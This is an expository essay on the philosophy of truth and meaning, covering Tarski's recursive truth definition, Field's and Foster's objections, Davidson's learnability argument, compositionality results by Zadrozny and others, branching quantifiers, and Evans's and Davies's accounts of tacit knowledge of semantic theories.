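- It satisfies "non F" if and only if it does not satisfy F.
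- It satisfies "(F o G)" if and only if it satisfies F or satisfies G.
- It satisfies "For all x, F" if and only if F is satisfied by every assignment that agrees with it on all variables other than x.

In the example, an assignment that pairs x with Maria satisfies neither "x dorme" nor "x canta", so no assignment satisfies "For all x, (x dorme o x canta)". A complete sentence has no variables left open, so either every assignment satisfies it or none does. Tarski defined a true sentence as one that every assignment satisfies.

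The definition also implies general laws, such as the law that exactly one of any two contradictory sentences is true. Tarski's standard of material adequacy requires only the T-sentences, not such laws.

### Every instance without the general principle

Instead of defining truth, we could take the T-sentences themselves as axioms, one for each sentence of the toy language. The resulting theory has infinitely many axioms, but they all follow one pattern, and it is correct about every sentence. Deflationists, who think there is little more to truth than the T-sentences, have often favoured theories of this kind. Now consider a principle about negation:

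For every sentence S, "non S" is true if and only if S is not true.

The theory can prove every instance of the principle. For example, "Anna dorme" is true if and only if Anna is asleep, and "non Anna dorme" is true if and only if Anna is not asleep. These two T-sentences imply that "non Anna dorme" is true if and only if "Anna dorme" is not true. The same argument works for any other sentence and its negation, but the theory can't prove the principle itself.

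To see why, suppose that it could. Suppose also that the theory's other axioms, about grammar and about people, are true and do not contain the word "true".

1. A proof has finitely many steps, so this one uses the T-sentences for only finitely many sentences, S₁ to Sₙ.
2. Reinterpret "true" so that it applies to those of S₁ to Sₙ that really are true, and to nothing else. The n T-sentences in the proof still hold. The other axioms hold as well, since the change doesn't affect them.
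3. Choose a sentence A that is longer than all of S₁ to Sₙ. There must be one, because "non" can make any sentence longer. "non A" is longer still, so neither A nor "non A" is among S₁ to Sₙ, and neither counts as true under the new interpretation.
4. The principle therefore fails for A. A is not true, but "non A" is not true either.
5. A valid proof can't lead from premises that hold to a conclusion that fails. So there is no such proof.

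For example, a proof might use only the T-sentences for "Anna dorme" and "non Anna dorme". The reinterpreted word "true" would apply correctly to both. But it would apply to neither "Carlo canta" nor "non Carlo canta", although one of them must be true. If the proof also used the T-sentences for those two, the same error would arise with another pair. Halbach (2012) notes in *axioms for truth* that any argument can use only finitely many of the T-sentences, but the generalisation needs all of them.

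Adding mathematical induction doesn't help. Induction is the rule that if all simple sentences have a property, and applying "non" or "o" to sentences with that property always produces another sentence with it, then all sentences have it. This rule holds for every property of sentences, including the one that "true" expresses after the reinterpretation.

For the same reason, the T-sentences don't prove other general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), Tarski noticed that they don't prove that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. *Strong and Weak Truth Principles*, by Wcisło and Łełyk, gives the example of "and". For any two particular sentences S and R, the theory can prove that "S and R" is true if and only if both are true, but it can't prove this for all sentences at once. Tarski rejected the theory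 as too weak.

The difficulty doesn't arise for the list of 24 sentences, because we could prove a general principle about them by checking every case, just as we could check that a + b = b + a throughout the table of 10,000 sums. With infinitely many sentences, we could never finish checking.

The usual remedy is to take the rules of the recursive definition as axioms. These few general rules imply all the T-sentences, which together don't imply the rules. The axioms are therefore useful, even though adopting them may look like assuming what we wanted to prove, since rule 4 is the principle about negation.

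The rules are stronger than the T-sentences even in arithmetic. If we add the T-sentences to the standard axioms for whole numbers, with induction for the word "true", we can prove no new facts about numbers. If we add the rules and the same induction, we can prove that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that this can't be proved from the axioms alone if they are consistent. Wcisło and Łełyk sketch the argument. All the axioms are true, and each step in a proof leads from truths to truths, so everything provable is true. Since no contradiction is true, none is provable. This argument depends on proving that all the axioms are true, but the T-sentences only let us prove it for each axiom separately.

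The rules need induction for this. Without it, they aren't even enough to prove that if a sentence formed by joining any finite number of sentences with "or" is true, at least one of those sentences is true. Rule 5 covers two sentences at a time, and only induction extends it to every finite number.

### Field's valence argument

The recursive definition explains how the truth of "(Anna dorme o Carlo canta)" depends on its parts. But its first two rules still only list what each name refers to and what each predicate applies to, without explaining why. Field (1972) argues in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that this gives only half of an explanation of truth.

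Field was concerned with physicalism, the view that physical facts ultimately explain all other facts. Tarski had hoped that his definitions would make the concept of truth acceptable to physicalists. According to Field, Tarski reduced truth to reference, which was an important achievement, but he then eliminated the word "refers" by listing each name with its object, and this doesn't reduce reference to anything.

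Field compares this with valence, a number that chemists assign to each element to describe how it combines with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined it like this:

An element has valence n if and only if it is sulphur and n = −2, or it is potassium and n = +1, or …

A definition that listed the valence of every element would have been correct in every case, but it would not have explained why potassium and sulphur combine as they do. Chemists found the explanation in the structure of atoms early in the twentieth century. Field argues that if they had failed, they would eventually have had to give up either the theory of valence or physicalism, and that writing out a list would not have let them keep both.

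The comparison also shows what recursion adds. Chemists assign valences to some groups of atoms as well as to single elements, and a group's valence depends on the valences of its elements and how they fit together. We would learn something about chemistry from rules for calculating a group's valence, just as we learn something about the toy language from rules 3 to 5. Defining the elements' valences by a list would add nothing to those rules. Field remarks that if such lists were enough, even witchcraft would be compatible with physics, as long as witches cast only finitely many spells. We could define "cast a spell on" by listing every witch with each of their victims.

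A list also doesn't explain what "Germany" would refer to if people had used the word for France, or what it is for one word to refer to different things in two languages. A real theory of reference should help with both. Field had some hope for causal theories like those Saul Kripke was then developing, in which "Cicero" refers to Cicero partly because speakers passed the name down from people who knew him.

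Scott Soames replied in 1984 that if Field's demand is fair, it must apply to logical words as well as to names and predicates. Rule 4 doesn't explain what speakers do that makes "non" mean "not", any more than rule 1 explains what they do that makes "Carlo" refer to Carlo. So Tarski would not have reduced truth to reference either. Soames preferred to drop the demand. He treated a language as an abstract object that has its meanings essentially, so a language in which "Germany" referred to France would be a different language, just as chess would be a different game if bishops moved like rooks. On this view, no physical fact has to explain why "Carlo" refers to Carlo in this language, but we do need to explain why a group of people speak this language and not another.

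Field had considered the idea that Tarski's languages were abstract objects, and objected that Tarski was describing languages that mathematicians had been writing for years. Even if Soames is right, his reply defends Tarski's definition but does not make the list an explanation of how people use names. The history connecting modern speakers to Cicero would still matter, but as part of explaining which language they speak.

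### Foster's objection

In 1967 the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed using truth definitions to explain what sentences mean, on condition that they show how a sentence's meaning depends on its parts. Soames, in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*, describes an immediate problem with such proposals: we expect a theory of meaning to tell us what sentences mean, but a theory of truth gives only their truth conditions. For example, it is true that

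"Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green,

because both sides are true. Yet somebody who learned only this would not know what "Snow is white" means. Tarski could exclude such cases by requiring the right side of a T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left. Davidson couldn't simply assume correct translations, because he wanted to shed light on meaning, and translation depends on meaning.

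Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, explains why Davidson at first thought it was enough for the theory to be true. A theory of a real language must cover sentences such as "That is white", which people can use about any object. Rules that matched "white" with green things would make this sentence true of grass and false of snow, so speakers' behaviour would soon refute them.

In 1976 John Foster and Brian Loar showed that this test is too weak. Suppose we change rule 2 in the toy language so that "dorme" applies to a person if and only if that person is asleep and the earth moves. Since the earth does move, "dorme" still applies to exactly the same people, and no sleeper anyone points to will reveal a mistake. The new rules imply that

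"Anna dorme" is true if and only if Anna is asleep and the earth moves.

This is true, but "Anna dorme" doesn't mean that Anna is asleep and the earth moves. The altered definition is also recursive, and it builds up the truth conditions of long sentences in the same way as the original. So a theory can have rules for combining the parts of sentences, and be right about the truth of every sentence, while giving the wrong meanings.

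Davidson replied that the T-sentences of a theory of meaning should not only fit what people actually say but also hold for cases that have not occurred, as laws of nature do. If the earth stopped moving, Italian speakers would presumably go on using "dorme" for people who were asleep. Only the original rule would still give the right result. Davidson's requirement is close to Woodward's, which is that an explanation must correctly describe what would happen if things were different.

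The reply works for the moving earth example but not for every added condition. Suppose "dorme" applies to a person if and only if that person is asleep and 2 + 2 = 4. Since 2 + 2 = 4 in every possible situation, this rule always gives the right truth conditions. It still gives the wrong meaning, because nobody who says "Anna dorme" is talking about arithmetic.

Davidson also required that an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs be able to support the theory with evidence. The interpreter would observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true in which circumstances, assume that the speaker is largely rational and mostly right about the surroundings, and look for the theory that best fits these observations and assumptions. An interpreter might reasonably leave out "and 2 + 2 = 4" because it complicates the theory without improving any prediction.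 But Ludwig doubts that choosing the simplest lawlike theory would always lead to the correct meanings.

Ludwig instead separates the theory of truth from what a person must know to use it as a theory of meaning. That person must also know that each rule translates the word it describes, as "is asleep" translates "dorme". Adding "and 2 + 2 = 4" to a rule breaks this condition, although every T-sentence stays true. The condition solves Foster's problem by relying on translation again, so it doesn't settle whether Davidson's evidence is enough to show that a theory meets it.

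## Whether a truth definition must explain semantic structure

A list of T-sentences gives each listed sentence's truth conditions without showing how those conditions depend on its words. Tarski, who wanted to define truth, had no objection to such a list for a language with finitely many sentences. Davidson objected because he wanted a theory that would help explain how people can learn and understand a language.

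### Davidson's argument from learnability

Davidson first set out his argument in 1965. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers understand sentences they have never met, and a language contains infinitely many of them.
2. Speakers have finite capacities. They die, each new word or rule takes them time to learn, and they never suddenly start to grasp meanings without any rule.
3. So they must work out what new sentences mean from a finite stock of words and rules.
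4. A theory of meaning should show how they can do this.
5. So it must derive the meaning of each sentence from finitely many parts.

Davidson used the argument against several theories of quotation and belief. For example, if every quotation were a separate word with no meaningful parts, English would have infinitely many basic words, and nobody could learn them all.

Davidson suggested in 1965 that a truth definition like Tarski's has the kind of structure such a theory needs, and he developed the idea in *Truth and Meaning* (1967). *Truth and Meaning* begins with phrases such as "the father of Annette", which need only two rules. "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" followed by a term refers to the father of whoever the term refers to. These rules also cover "the father of the father of Annette" and every longer phrase of this kind, without assigning an object to "the father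 of" itself.

Davidson wanted similar rules for whole sentences, from which one could prove statements of the form "s means that p". He thought the logic of "means that" would raise problems as hard as those the theory was supposed to solve, so he replaced "means that" with "is true if and only if", which produced Tarski's T-sentences. Learnability gave him a reason to want finitely many rules, but he chose rules about truth because, as he admitted, "we have no other idea how to turn the trick".

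Davidson also granted that such a theory reveals nothing new about when any single sentence is true. It relates truth conditions we already know to words that recur in other sentences, which the list of T-sentences does not do.

### Testing the premises

Pagin (2019), in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work*, objects that Davidson assumes that languages contain infinitely many sentences with different meanings, though nobody can observe this. Davidson's argument depends on the meanings being different, because a language with infinitely many sentences would still be easy to learn if every sentence with an even number of letters meant one thing and all the rest meant another.

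But Pagin notes that a very large finite number might support the argument just as well. With 1,000 names and 1,000 verbs, one can form a billion sentences like "Anna admires Carlo". Learning them separately, at one second each, would take about 32 years without a break. Joining any two of them with "and" gives a billion billion more, which would take about 32 billion years.

The premise about time also needs a small change to rule out learning times that shrink towards zero too quickly. If the first word took an hour to learn, the next half an hour, the next a quarter of an hour, and so on, a speaker could learn infinitely many words in two hours.

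The difference between working out a meaning and working it out from the meanings of the parts is more serious. If a language is compositional, replacing a part with another that has the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. Pagin points out that a language can break this condition and still be learnable. Suppose "canta" means "is singing" after a name of up to four letters and "is whistling" after a longer one, and that "Anna" and "Annetta" are names for the same woman. "Anna canta" and "Annetta canta" then differ in meaning, but a child could still learn the rule quickly. Pagin still thinks compositionality helps explain how people understand new sentences, because the calculations would be more complex without it.

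*Truth and Meaning* also argues that grammar and a dictionary are not enough to show how a sentence's truth depends on its parts. Philosophers still disagree about this for "Plato believed that the realm of ideas is real", even though we know its words and its grammar is fairly simple.

Commentators disagree about what Davidson was trying to prove. Ludwig reads him as arguing that natural languages are compositional because finite beings master infinitely many meanings. Pagin once read him this way too, but Davidson replied in 1999 that he had always taken compositionality as given. Pagin now thinks that Davidson argued only that a theory of meaning must show how sentences depend on their parts. This argument is more modest, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts that languages are compositional. *Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) rejects even the modest version, arguing that Davidson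 has not shown that we need such a theory to explain how people learn a language.

### Quantifiers that range over names

Even if a theory must explain structure, it is unclear how much it must explain. Tarski used satisfaction partly because a language may have no name for somebody, as the toy language has none for Maria. The alternative is a substitutional quantifier, which makes "For all x, (x dorme o x canta)" true if replacing x with any name in the language gives a true sentence, even if Maria is neither sleeping nor singing. The rule for this quantifier mentions only names and sentences, not people.

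Around 1970 John Wallace argued that such a definition must reintroduce satisfaction, and Davidson agreed. Bezembinder (2018) reconstructs the dispute in *Substitutional Quantification, Satisfaction and Denotation*. Wallace required a theory of truth to have finitely many axioms, because one that adopted every T-sentence as an axiom would analyse nothing. Suppose a theory has the T-sentences for "Anna dorme" and "Carlo dorme", and a rule that "For some x, x dorme" is true if and only if replacing "x" in "x dorme" with some name gives a true sentence. From these we can't prove that "For some x, x dorme" is true if and only if somebody is asleep, since the only sleeper might be Maria. To prove it, we would need axioms about what each name refers to, a rule connecting "dorme" with the people referred to, and the assumption that everybody has a name. But with these additions we could define satisfaction.

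Saul Kripke replied in 1976 that Wallace had mixed up two quantifiers. The right side of a T-sentence should translate the left, and "somebody is asleep" doesn't translate a sentence about names. If the metalanguage also has a substitutional quantifier, the theory can prove the correct T-sentences. Kripke also proved that once truth is settled for the simple sentences, the rules for "not", "and" and the substitutional quantifier settle it for all the others. The names need not refer to anything. In one of his examples they are strings of the letters a and b, and M(s, t) is true when t is s written backwards, so M(abb, bba) is true and M(abb, bab) is false.

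Bezembinder accepts the proof but asks how we settle truth for the simple sentences. A list is enough if there are finitely many, but if there are infinitely many, as with the strings, we need a general rule for every sentence of the form M(s, t). Bezembinder regards such a rule as satisfaction under another name. This seems only half right, because the rule connects a predicate with the things it holds of but doesn't need the assignments to variables that Tarski introduced to deal with quantifiers.

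Baldwin's *Kripke, Pseudo-Kripke, and Wallace* (1978) defends Wallace in a different way, arguing that Kripke had not shown that an explanatory theory of quantifiers could do without the assumption that everything has a name. Kripke had proved that his rules define truth for such a language, but Wallace also wanted a theory of truth to show how language connects to the world.

### Simple sentences and complex ones

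Sher separates two explanatory tasks that a recursive definition of truth leaves open. Reductionist theories, such as Field's, try to explain the truth of simple sentences, for example by finding out what makes "Carlo" refer to Carlo. Structuralist theories, such as Davidson's, try to explain what complexity contributes to truth, and are compatible with reductionist ones.

Complexity can also mean several things. Sher distinguishes three kinds of structure, which happened to coincide in the simple language Tarski used as his example in 1933.

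- **Logical structure** is the pattern formed by words such as "not", "or" and "every". Grammar can't pick these words out. "Is identical to" and "is a sibling of" have the same grammar, but only identity is logical, because it depends on nothing about the particular nature of the things compared.
- **Iterative structure** comes from operations that can apply to their own results, as "the father of" does. This operation isn't logical. Identity is logical but not iterative, since "Anna = Maria" is a sentence, and another "=" can't join it to a name.
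- **Compositional structure** is structure for which the parts' values and their combination fix the value of the whole. "Anna believes that" can be repeated as often as one likes, but the truth or falsity of "snow is white" doesn't settle whether Anna believes it.

Sher thinks logical structure most needs a philosophical explanation, because valid inference depends on it. Iterative structure is of more technical interest, but it is the source of the infinity in Davidson's argument, since a language with finitely many words has infinitely many sentences only if speakers can repeat some operation without limit. The argument therefore requires finite rules that can handle repetition, but it doesn't follow that the rules must be compositional.

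### The villagers and the townsmen

Standard logic puts quantifiers in a single row, where each can depend on all those before it. In 1959 Leon Henkin devised a language in which they can also branch into separate lines, so that a quantifier depends only on earlier ones in its own line. Sher illustrates this with a variation on an example of Jaakko Hintikka's:

Every villager has a relative and every townsman has a relative who all hate each other.

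Suppose there are two villagers, Rosa and Sergio. Rosa's only relative is Rita, and Sergio's is Sandro. Tito is the only townsman and has two relatives, Ugo and Vera. Rita and Ugo hate each other, and so do Sandro and Vera, but nobody else hates anybody. If we can choose Tito's relative after hearing which villager we have, we can always find a pair who hate each other, by choosing Ugo for Rosa and Vera for Sergio. But the sentence requires a single choice for Tito that works for both villagers, and neither Ugo nor Vera does.

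We can't express this requirement by reordering the quantifiers in a single row. The choice of a villager's relative has to come after "every villager", and the choice of a townsman's relative after "every townsman". In any such order, the last choice of a relative comes after both phrases, so it can depend on both the villager and the townsman.

Henkin stated the truth conditions by translating such sentences into a logic that can also quantify over functions. Let R(x, y, z, w) mean that y is a relative of x, w is a relative of z, and y and w hate each other, where x is a villager and z a townsman. The translations are

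single row: ∃f ∃h ∀x ∀z R(x, f(x), z, h(x, z))

two lines: ∃f ∃h ∀x ∀z R(x, f(x), z, h(z))

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". The function f assigns a relative to each villager, and h assigns one to each townsman. When the quantifiers are written on one line, h can also depend on the villager, so h(Rosa, Tito) can be Ugo and h(Sergio, Tito) can be Vera. When they are written on two lines, h depends only on the townsman, so h(Tito) has only one value.

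The logic used for the translation has an ordinary compositional truth definition, but the translation itself isn't compositional. It translates each arrangement of quantifiers as a whole, and quantifiers can combine in infinitely many ways. Even so, the procedure has finitely many steps, and the translations show clearly what each choice depends on.

Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu instead define truth by a game. In Sher's version, Nature chooses the villager and the townsman and tries to make the sentence false, while Humanity chooses the relatives and tries to make it true. The sentence is true if Humanity has a strategy that always wins, and false if Nature has one. When the quantifiers branch, Humanity must choose Tito's relative without knowing which villager Nature picked, like a team whose members can't communicate.

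In the example, Humanity has no strategy that always wins, and Nature has none either, because Humanity might guess correctly. The sentence is therefore neither true nor false on this definition, whereas Henkin's translation is false, though the two methods agree about which sentences are true. The games aren't compositional either, because a player's chances in one part of a sentence depend on what the player knows about moves made outside it.

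In 1997 Wilfrid Hodges gave these languages a fully compositional truth definition. In Tarski's definition, a single assignment satisfies an expression. Hodges used sets of assignments, so his definition can require the same choice of Tito's relative throughout a set. In 2001 Sher found that it showed less clearly than Henkin's translation how the order of quantifiers affects truth. Nobody had yet extended Hodges's definition to quantifiers such as "exactly six", but a version of Henkin's translation could handle them. That version distinguishes "Six boys have each dated six girls", which may involve thirty-six girls, from "Exactly six boys and exactly six girls have all dated each other".

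Sher's preference is a judgment about clarity, and other readers may find Hodges's definition clear enough. But Davidson's argument gives no reason to reject Henkin's method or the games for not being compositional, because both have finite rules and show how the quantifiers affect truth.

### Why compositionality alone is cheap

Hodges made his definition compositional by changing what satisfies an expression. If we may assign any values we like, we can easily give any language a compositional definition. Let m be any assignment of meanings to expressions, however irregular, and redefine the meaning of each expression e as the pair (e, m(e)). To find the new meaning of a whole made of s and t, we take s and t from their pairs, combine them into st, and look up m(st), which gives us the pair (st, m(st)).

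The new meanings are compositional because the parts' meanings and order determine the meaning of the whole. Yet they don't explain why the whole means what it does, because we still have to look up its meaning in the old assignment. Swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, but only because no two expressions are synonymous any more.

Theo Janssen showed in 1986 that every reasonable semantic theory has a compositional equivalent. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved a version in 1994 in which the new meaning of each expression s is a function, μ(s), with two kinds of entry:

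μ(s)(s) = m(s)

μ(s)(μ(t)) = μ(st), for every expression t

The first entry stores the old meaning. The others ensure that applying the meaning of s to the meaning of t gives the meaning of st. A function may have to take itself as an input, since μ(ss) = μ(s)(μ(s)), so Zadrozny uses a form of set theory that allows this. Even idioms become compositional, because the function for "high" can have one entry for "wall" and an unrelated one for "seas".

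Zadrozny concluded that compositionality is an empty requirement unless we also restrict the rules of combination, and used numerals as an example. If we build numerals by adding digits on the right, putting D after N gives 10 × N + D, so 72 followed by 5 is 725. If we add digits on the left, the calculation depends on the length of the numeral, since 7 is worth 70 in front of 5 but 700 in front of 25. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the two values always gives the right answer. No other function of the values can do so either, because "5" and "05" have the same value but become 75 and 705 with a 7 in front.

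We can solve the problem by including a numeral's length in its meaning. If a numeral has value n and length k, putting the digit d in front gives value d × 10ᵏ + n and length k + 1. This also changes the meanings, but a short rule now covers every numeral and shows why the extra zero matters. A semantics that pairs each numeral with its old value would also be compositional, but it provides no such rule. Zadrozny later proposed, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, that only the simplest semantics obeying the principle should count as compositional, which would favour the short rule.

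In response to Zadrozny's 1994 theorem, Kazmi and Pelletier argued that his functions are not the original meanings, and that the same reasoning would let every expression mean itself. Westerståhl and Janssen objected that two expressions with the same original meaning can have different new ones.

Lappin and Zadrozny reply in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that one can recover the original meanings from the functions, but not from expressions that mean themselves. They also prove that a version of the construction gives the same new meaning to any two expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. No compositional assignment can give the same meaning to two expressions that are not interchangeable, such as "5" and "05".

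This answers the technical objection, but the critics were right that it matters whether we keep the original meanings. Every language is compositional if we can change the meanings freely, but compositionality is a real restriction if a numeral's meaning has to be its value, and numerals built by adding digits on the left don't satisfy it.

### The deflationist answer

Deflationists can agree that a theory of meaning should explain structure but deny that a theory of truth should. In their view, calling "Snow is white" true is little more than another way of saying that snow is white. How "snow" and "white" combine is a question about the language, and explaining the concept of truth doesn't require answering it. Davidson gave them some support by remarking that truth played no obvious role in his original problem of how the meanings of sentences depend on words.

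Khatchirian (2018), in *Truth, Meaning, and Interpretation*, discusses an argument of this kind by Michael Williams. In

"La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white,

The predicate "is true" turns the name of a French sentence into a complete English sentence, which "if and only if" can then connect to "snow is white". Khatchirian notes that if the theory only has to pair French sentences with English ones, any other predicate would work as well, perhaps even a meaningless one.

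The rules for logical words may also seem to support the deflationists. The rule that "(S o R)" is true if and only if S is true or R is true uses "or" to explain "o", so, as Sher observes, it doesn't help anyone who is unsure whether "or" includes the case where both are true. To remedy this, Sher proposes an independent account of what makes a word logical and what each logical word contributes to truth. A deflationist could welcome this account but treat it as part of logic.

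A harder problem for deflationists is that the T-sentences alone don't prove general principles about truth, such as the principle that a sentence's negation is true exactly when the sentence is not true. Deflationists can add the recursive rules as axioms, but then their theory of truth describes semantic structure. They might reply that they need the rules only to prove generalisations, and that the rules don't explain what makes any particular sentence true.

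Khatchirian accepts that the meaning of "true" may not matter if the theory only has to help an interpreter pair sentences, but thinks that a theory of meaning should first explain speakers' knowledge of their own language, which consists partly in knowing when its sentences are true. A meaningless predicate could not express that knowledge. This is a good reply if understanding a sentence involves knowing its truth conditions, but a deflationist need not accept that it does. In either case, the reason to demand structure is that speakers understand new sentences. Someone who only wanted to define truth for the toy language's first 24 sentences could still use a list.

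## Rules that fit behaviour and rules that produce it

Davidson wanted a theory of meaning to show how people can understand sentences they have never met. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, he was not interested in whether speakers know the theory's axioms. Other philosophers were, but their question is hard to answer because quite different sets of rules can yield the same T-sentences. If two theories are right about every sentence, a speaker might be using either of them, or neither.

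### Quine's schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one based on Latin grammar and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Both count the same strings of words as sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it, because in Quine's sense a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

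Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but guide none of them. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules, which is something between fitting and guiding. One of two equivalent grammars can then be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could support it. Showing that speech conforms to the rules isn't enough, because falling stones also conform to the law of falling bodies.

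Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Quine objected to asking native speakers which division is right, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves. He thought other behaviour might help, such as which changes to a sentence, or which inferences from it, speakers accept.

Choosing the simplest grammar would not settle the question either, because the dispute only matters when two manageable grammars agree on every sentence. If every rival were too complicated to manage, linguists could pick the simple one and ignore what speakers have in mind. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, add that any theory with finitely many axioms can be rewritten with different axioms in infinitely many ways, so there will always be rivals of some kind.

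### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the British philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine's question for a very small language. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and a predicate followed by a name is a sentence. That makes 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. One is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The first is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The axiom for "Ga" has the same form but requires John to be happy, and the axiom for "Fb" requires Harry to be bald.

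The other theory has twenty-one axioms:

- **Ten for names:** "a" refers to John, "b" refers to Harry, and so on.
- **Ten for predicates:** an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald, it satisfies "G" if and only if it is happy, and so on.
- **One for combining them:** a predicate followed by a name is a true sentence if and only if the object the name refers to satisfies the predicate.

By the last axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" refers to satisfies "F". That object is John, and he satisfies "F" if and only if he is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is the first axiom on the list. The other 99 T-sentences follow in the same way. Both theories are therefore materially adequate, and what speakers say about when a sentence is true cannot be evidence for one over the other.

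Evans thought the theories would differ if we took their axioms to describe the causes of a speaker's judgments. On the list theory, a speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, while on the other theory they have one state for each word, and each state helps them understand ten sentences. Evans called being in such a state tacit knowledge. Someone tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, for any predicate they understand, they are disposed to take that predicate followed by "a" as a statement about John. Evans required a real physical state behind this disposition, because a disposition that only summarised the speaker's judgments would fit both theories.

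Evans didn't regard tacit knowledge as a kind of belief. Wright illustrates this with an example that goes back to Evans. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. A rat that the food has made ill just avoids it, so calling its state a belief adds nothing. Tacit knowledge of what a word means is like the rat's state, because its only use is in understanding sentences that contain the word. Johnson and Lepore report a similar argument by Stephen Stich. Suppose you tacitly know a rule of grammar, and a theorist convinces you that you will receive a million dollars if English obeys this rule. You won't conclude that you are about to be rich, because your tacit knowledge of the rule doesn't combine with your ordinary beliefs.

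### Patterns of learning and loss

If a speaker has a separate state for each sentence, an injury could destroy the understanding of "Fa" and leave the other 99 sentences intact. If the speaker has one state for each word, an injury that destroys the understanding of "Fa" must damage the state for "a", the state for "F", or both. The speaker would then also stop understanding nine other sentences, or eighteen if both states were damaged.

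Even one case could be strong evidence. Suppose a speaker loses exactly ten of 100 sentences, and all ten contain the same word. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100, and only twenty of them give ten sentences that share a word. If the speaker had 100 separate states and lost ten at random, the chance of this result would be about one in 870 billion.

Learning gives similar evidence. Ten sentences can contain all twenty words if each introduces a new name and a new predicate. If people who have learned only these ten also understand the other 90, they are unlikely to have a separate state for each sentence. Johnson and Lepore mention that Evans suggested a third kind of evidence, how people perceive the structure of the sentences they hear.

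Evans thought a full account of the brain would settle the question. Wright disagrees because he thinks we would use the evidence from learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept.

Johnson and Lepore point out that Quine's challenge contains two questions. The first is how there could be evidence for one grammar over an equivalent one, and the second is whether such evidence exists. If people under hypnosis wrote down the rules they follow, that would be evidence, but imagining this doesn't provide any. Evans's examples answer the first question, but answering the second requires actual records of what speakers learn and lose.

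### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

Martin Davies refined Evans's test in a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?" The difference is between the theory with twenty-one axioms and one with twenty. The smaller theory keeps the axioms for names but has no separate axiom for combining words. Instead, each predicate's axiom covers the combination:

- For any name, "F" followed by that name is true if and only if the object the name refers to is bald.

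This theory yields the same 100 T-sentences, and losing a word has the same effect as before. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on this debate, Davies distinguishes the two theories by how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose a speaker discovers that putting a predicate before a name describes how someone used to be, so that "Fa" means that John was once bald. With a separate axiom for combination, changing that axiom corrects all 100 sentences. With only twenty axioms, changing the axiom for "F" corrects ten sentences, and the speaker has to make the same change for each of the other nine predicates.

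| Theory | Sentences lost with one word's axiom | Changes needed to revise how words combine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 axioms | None has its own axiom for a word | 100 |
| 20 axioms | 10 | 10 |
| 21 axioms | 10 | 1 |

So if a speaker learns this about "F" and at once understands "G" and "H" in the new way too, that is evidence for the twenty-one axioms, unless the speaker consciously worked out the other cases.

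Davies's mirror constraint is the general requirement that a theory's derivations should match the causes of the speaker's understanding. Where the theory uses one axiom to derive several T-sentences, the speaker should have one state that helps produce the understanding of all those sentences.

Davies also showed that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores 100 separate T-sentences in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. Each cell needs two nutrients to keep its memory, one piped along the rows and the other along the columns, so a blockage wipes out ten sentences that share a name or a predicate. The losses look just like those of a speaker with one state per word, but the pipes carry only nutrients, regardless of what the cells store. The calculation of one in 870 billion fails here because it assumed that sentences are lost independently.

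Revision is a better test because it depends on what the speaker takes the words to mean. The 2020 essay doubts that it is enough to separate rules that produce behaviour from rules that only fit it, since there might be a misleading case for revision as well. Such a case would be harder to construct. Suppose a device rewrote the other nine entries for a name whenever one of them changed. The right new content differs from one predicate to the next, so the device would need information about whom the name refers to. It would then serve the same function as the axiom for that name.

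### Wright's objections

Wright asks why this evidence should favour axioms about reference and satisfaction. We could keep the list of 100 T-sentences and add the hypothesis that a single physical state in the brain helps to cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a". The expanded list would predict the same losses without any axiom about what "a" refers to. According to the 2020 essay, Alexander Miller replied that any theory that has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention.

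Another possible reply concerns how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose the speaker learns that "a" refers to Peter and not to John. The hypothesis about the brain implies that the speaker's understanding of ten sentences may change together, but not what it will change to. To predict that "Fa" will now be about Peter's baldness and "Ga" about his happiness, we would have to add that the shared state connects "a" with a person, as the axiom for "a" already does.

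Wright also notices that Evans ascribes twenty states to a speaker who supposedly knows twenty-one axioms. On Evans's definition, anyone who tacitly knows what the names and predicates mean can already combine them correctly, so no state is left for the axiom about combination. Yet without that axiom the theory can't yield any T-sentences. Davies's work suggests that if speakers can revise all their combinations at once, they have a twenty-first state that Evans overlooked, and that if they can't, the theory with twenty axioms describes them better.

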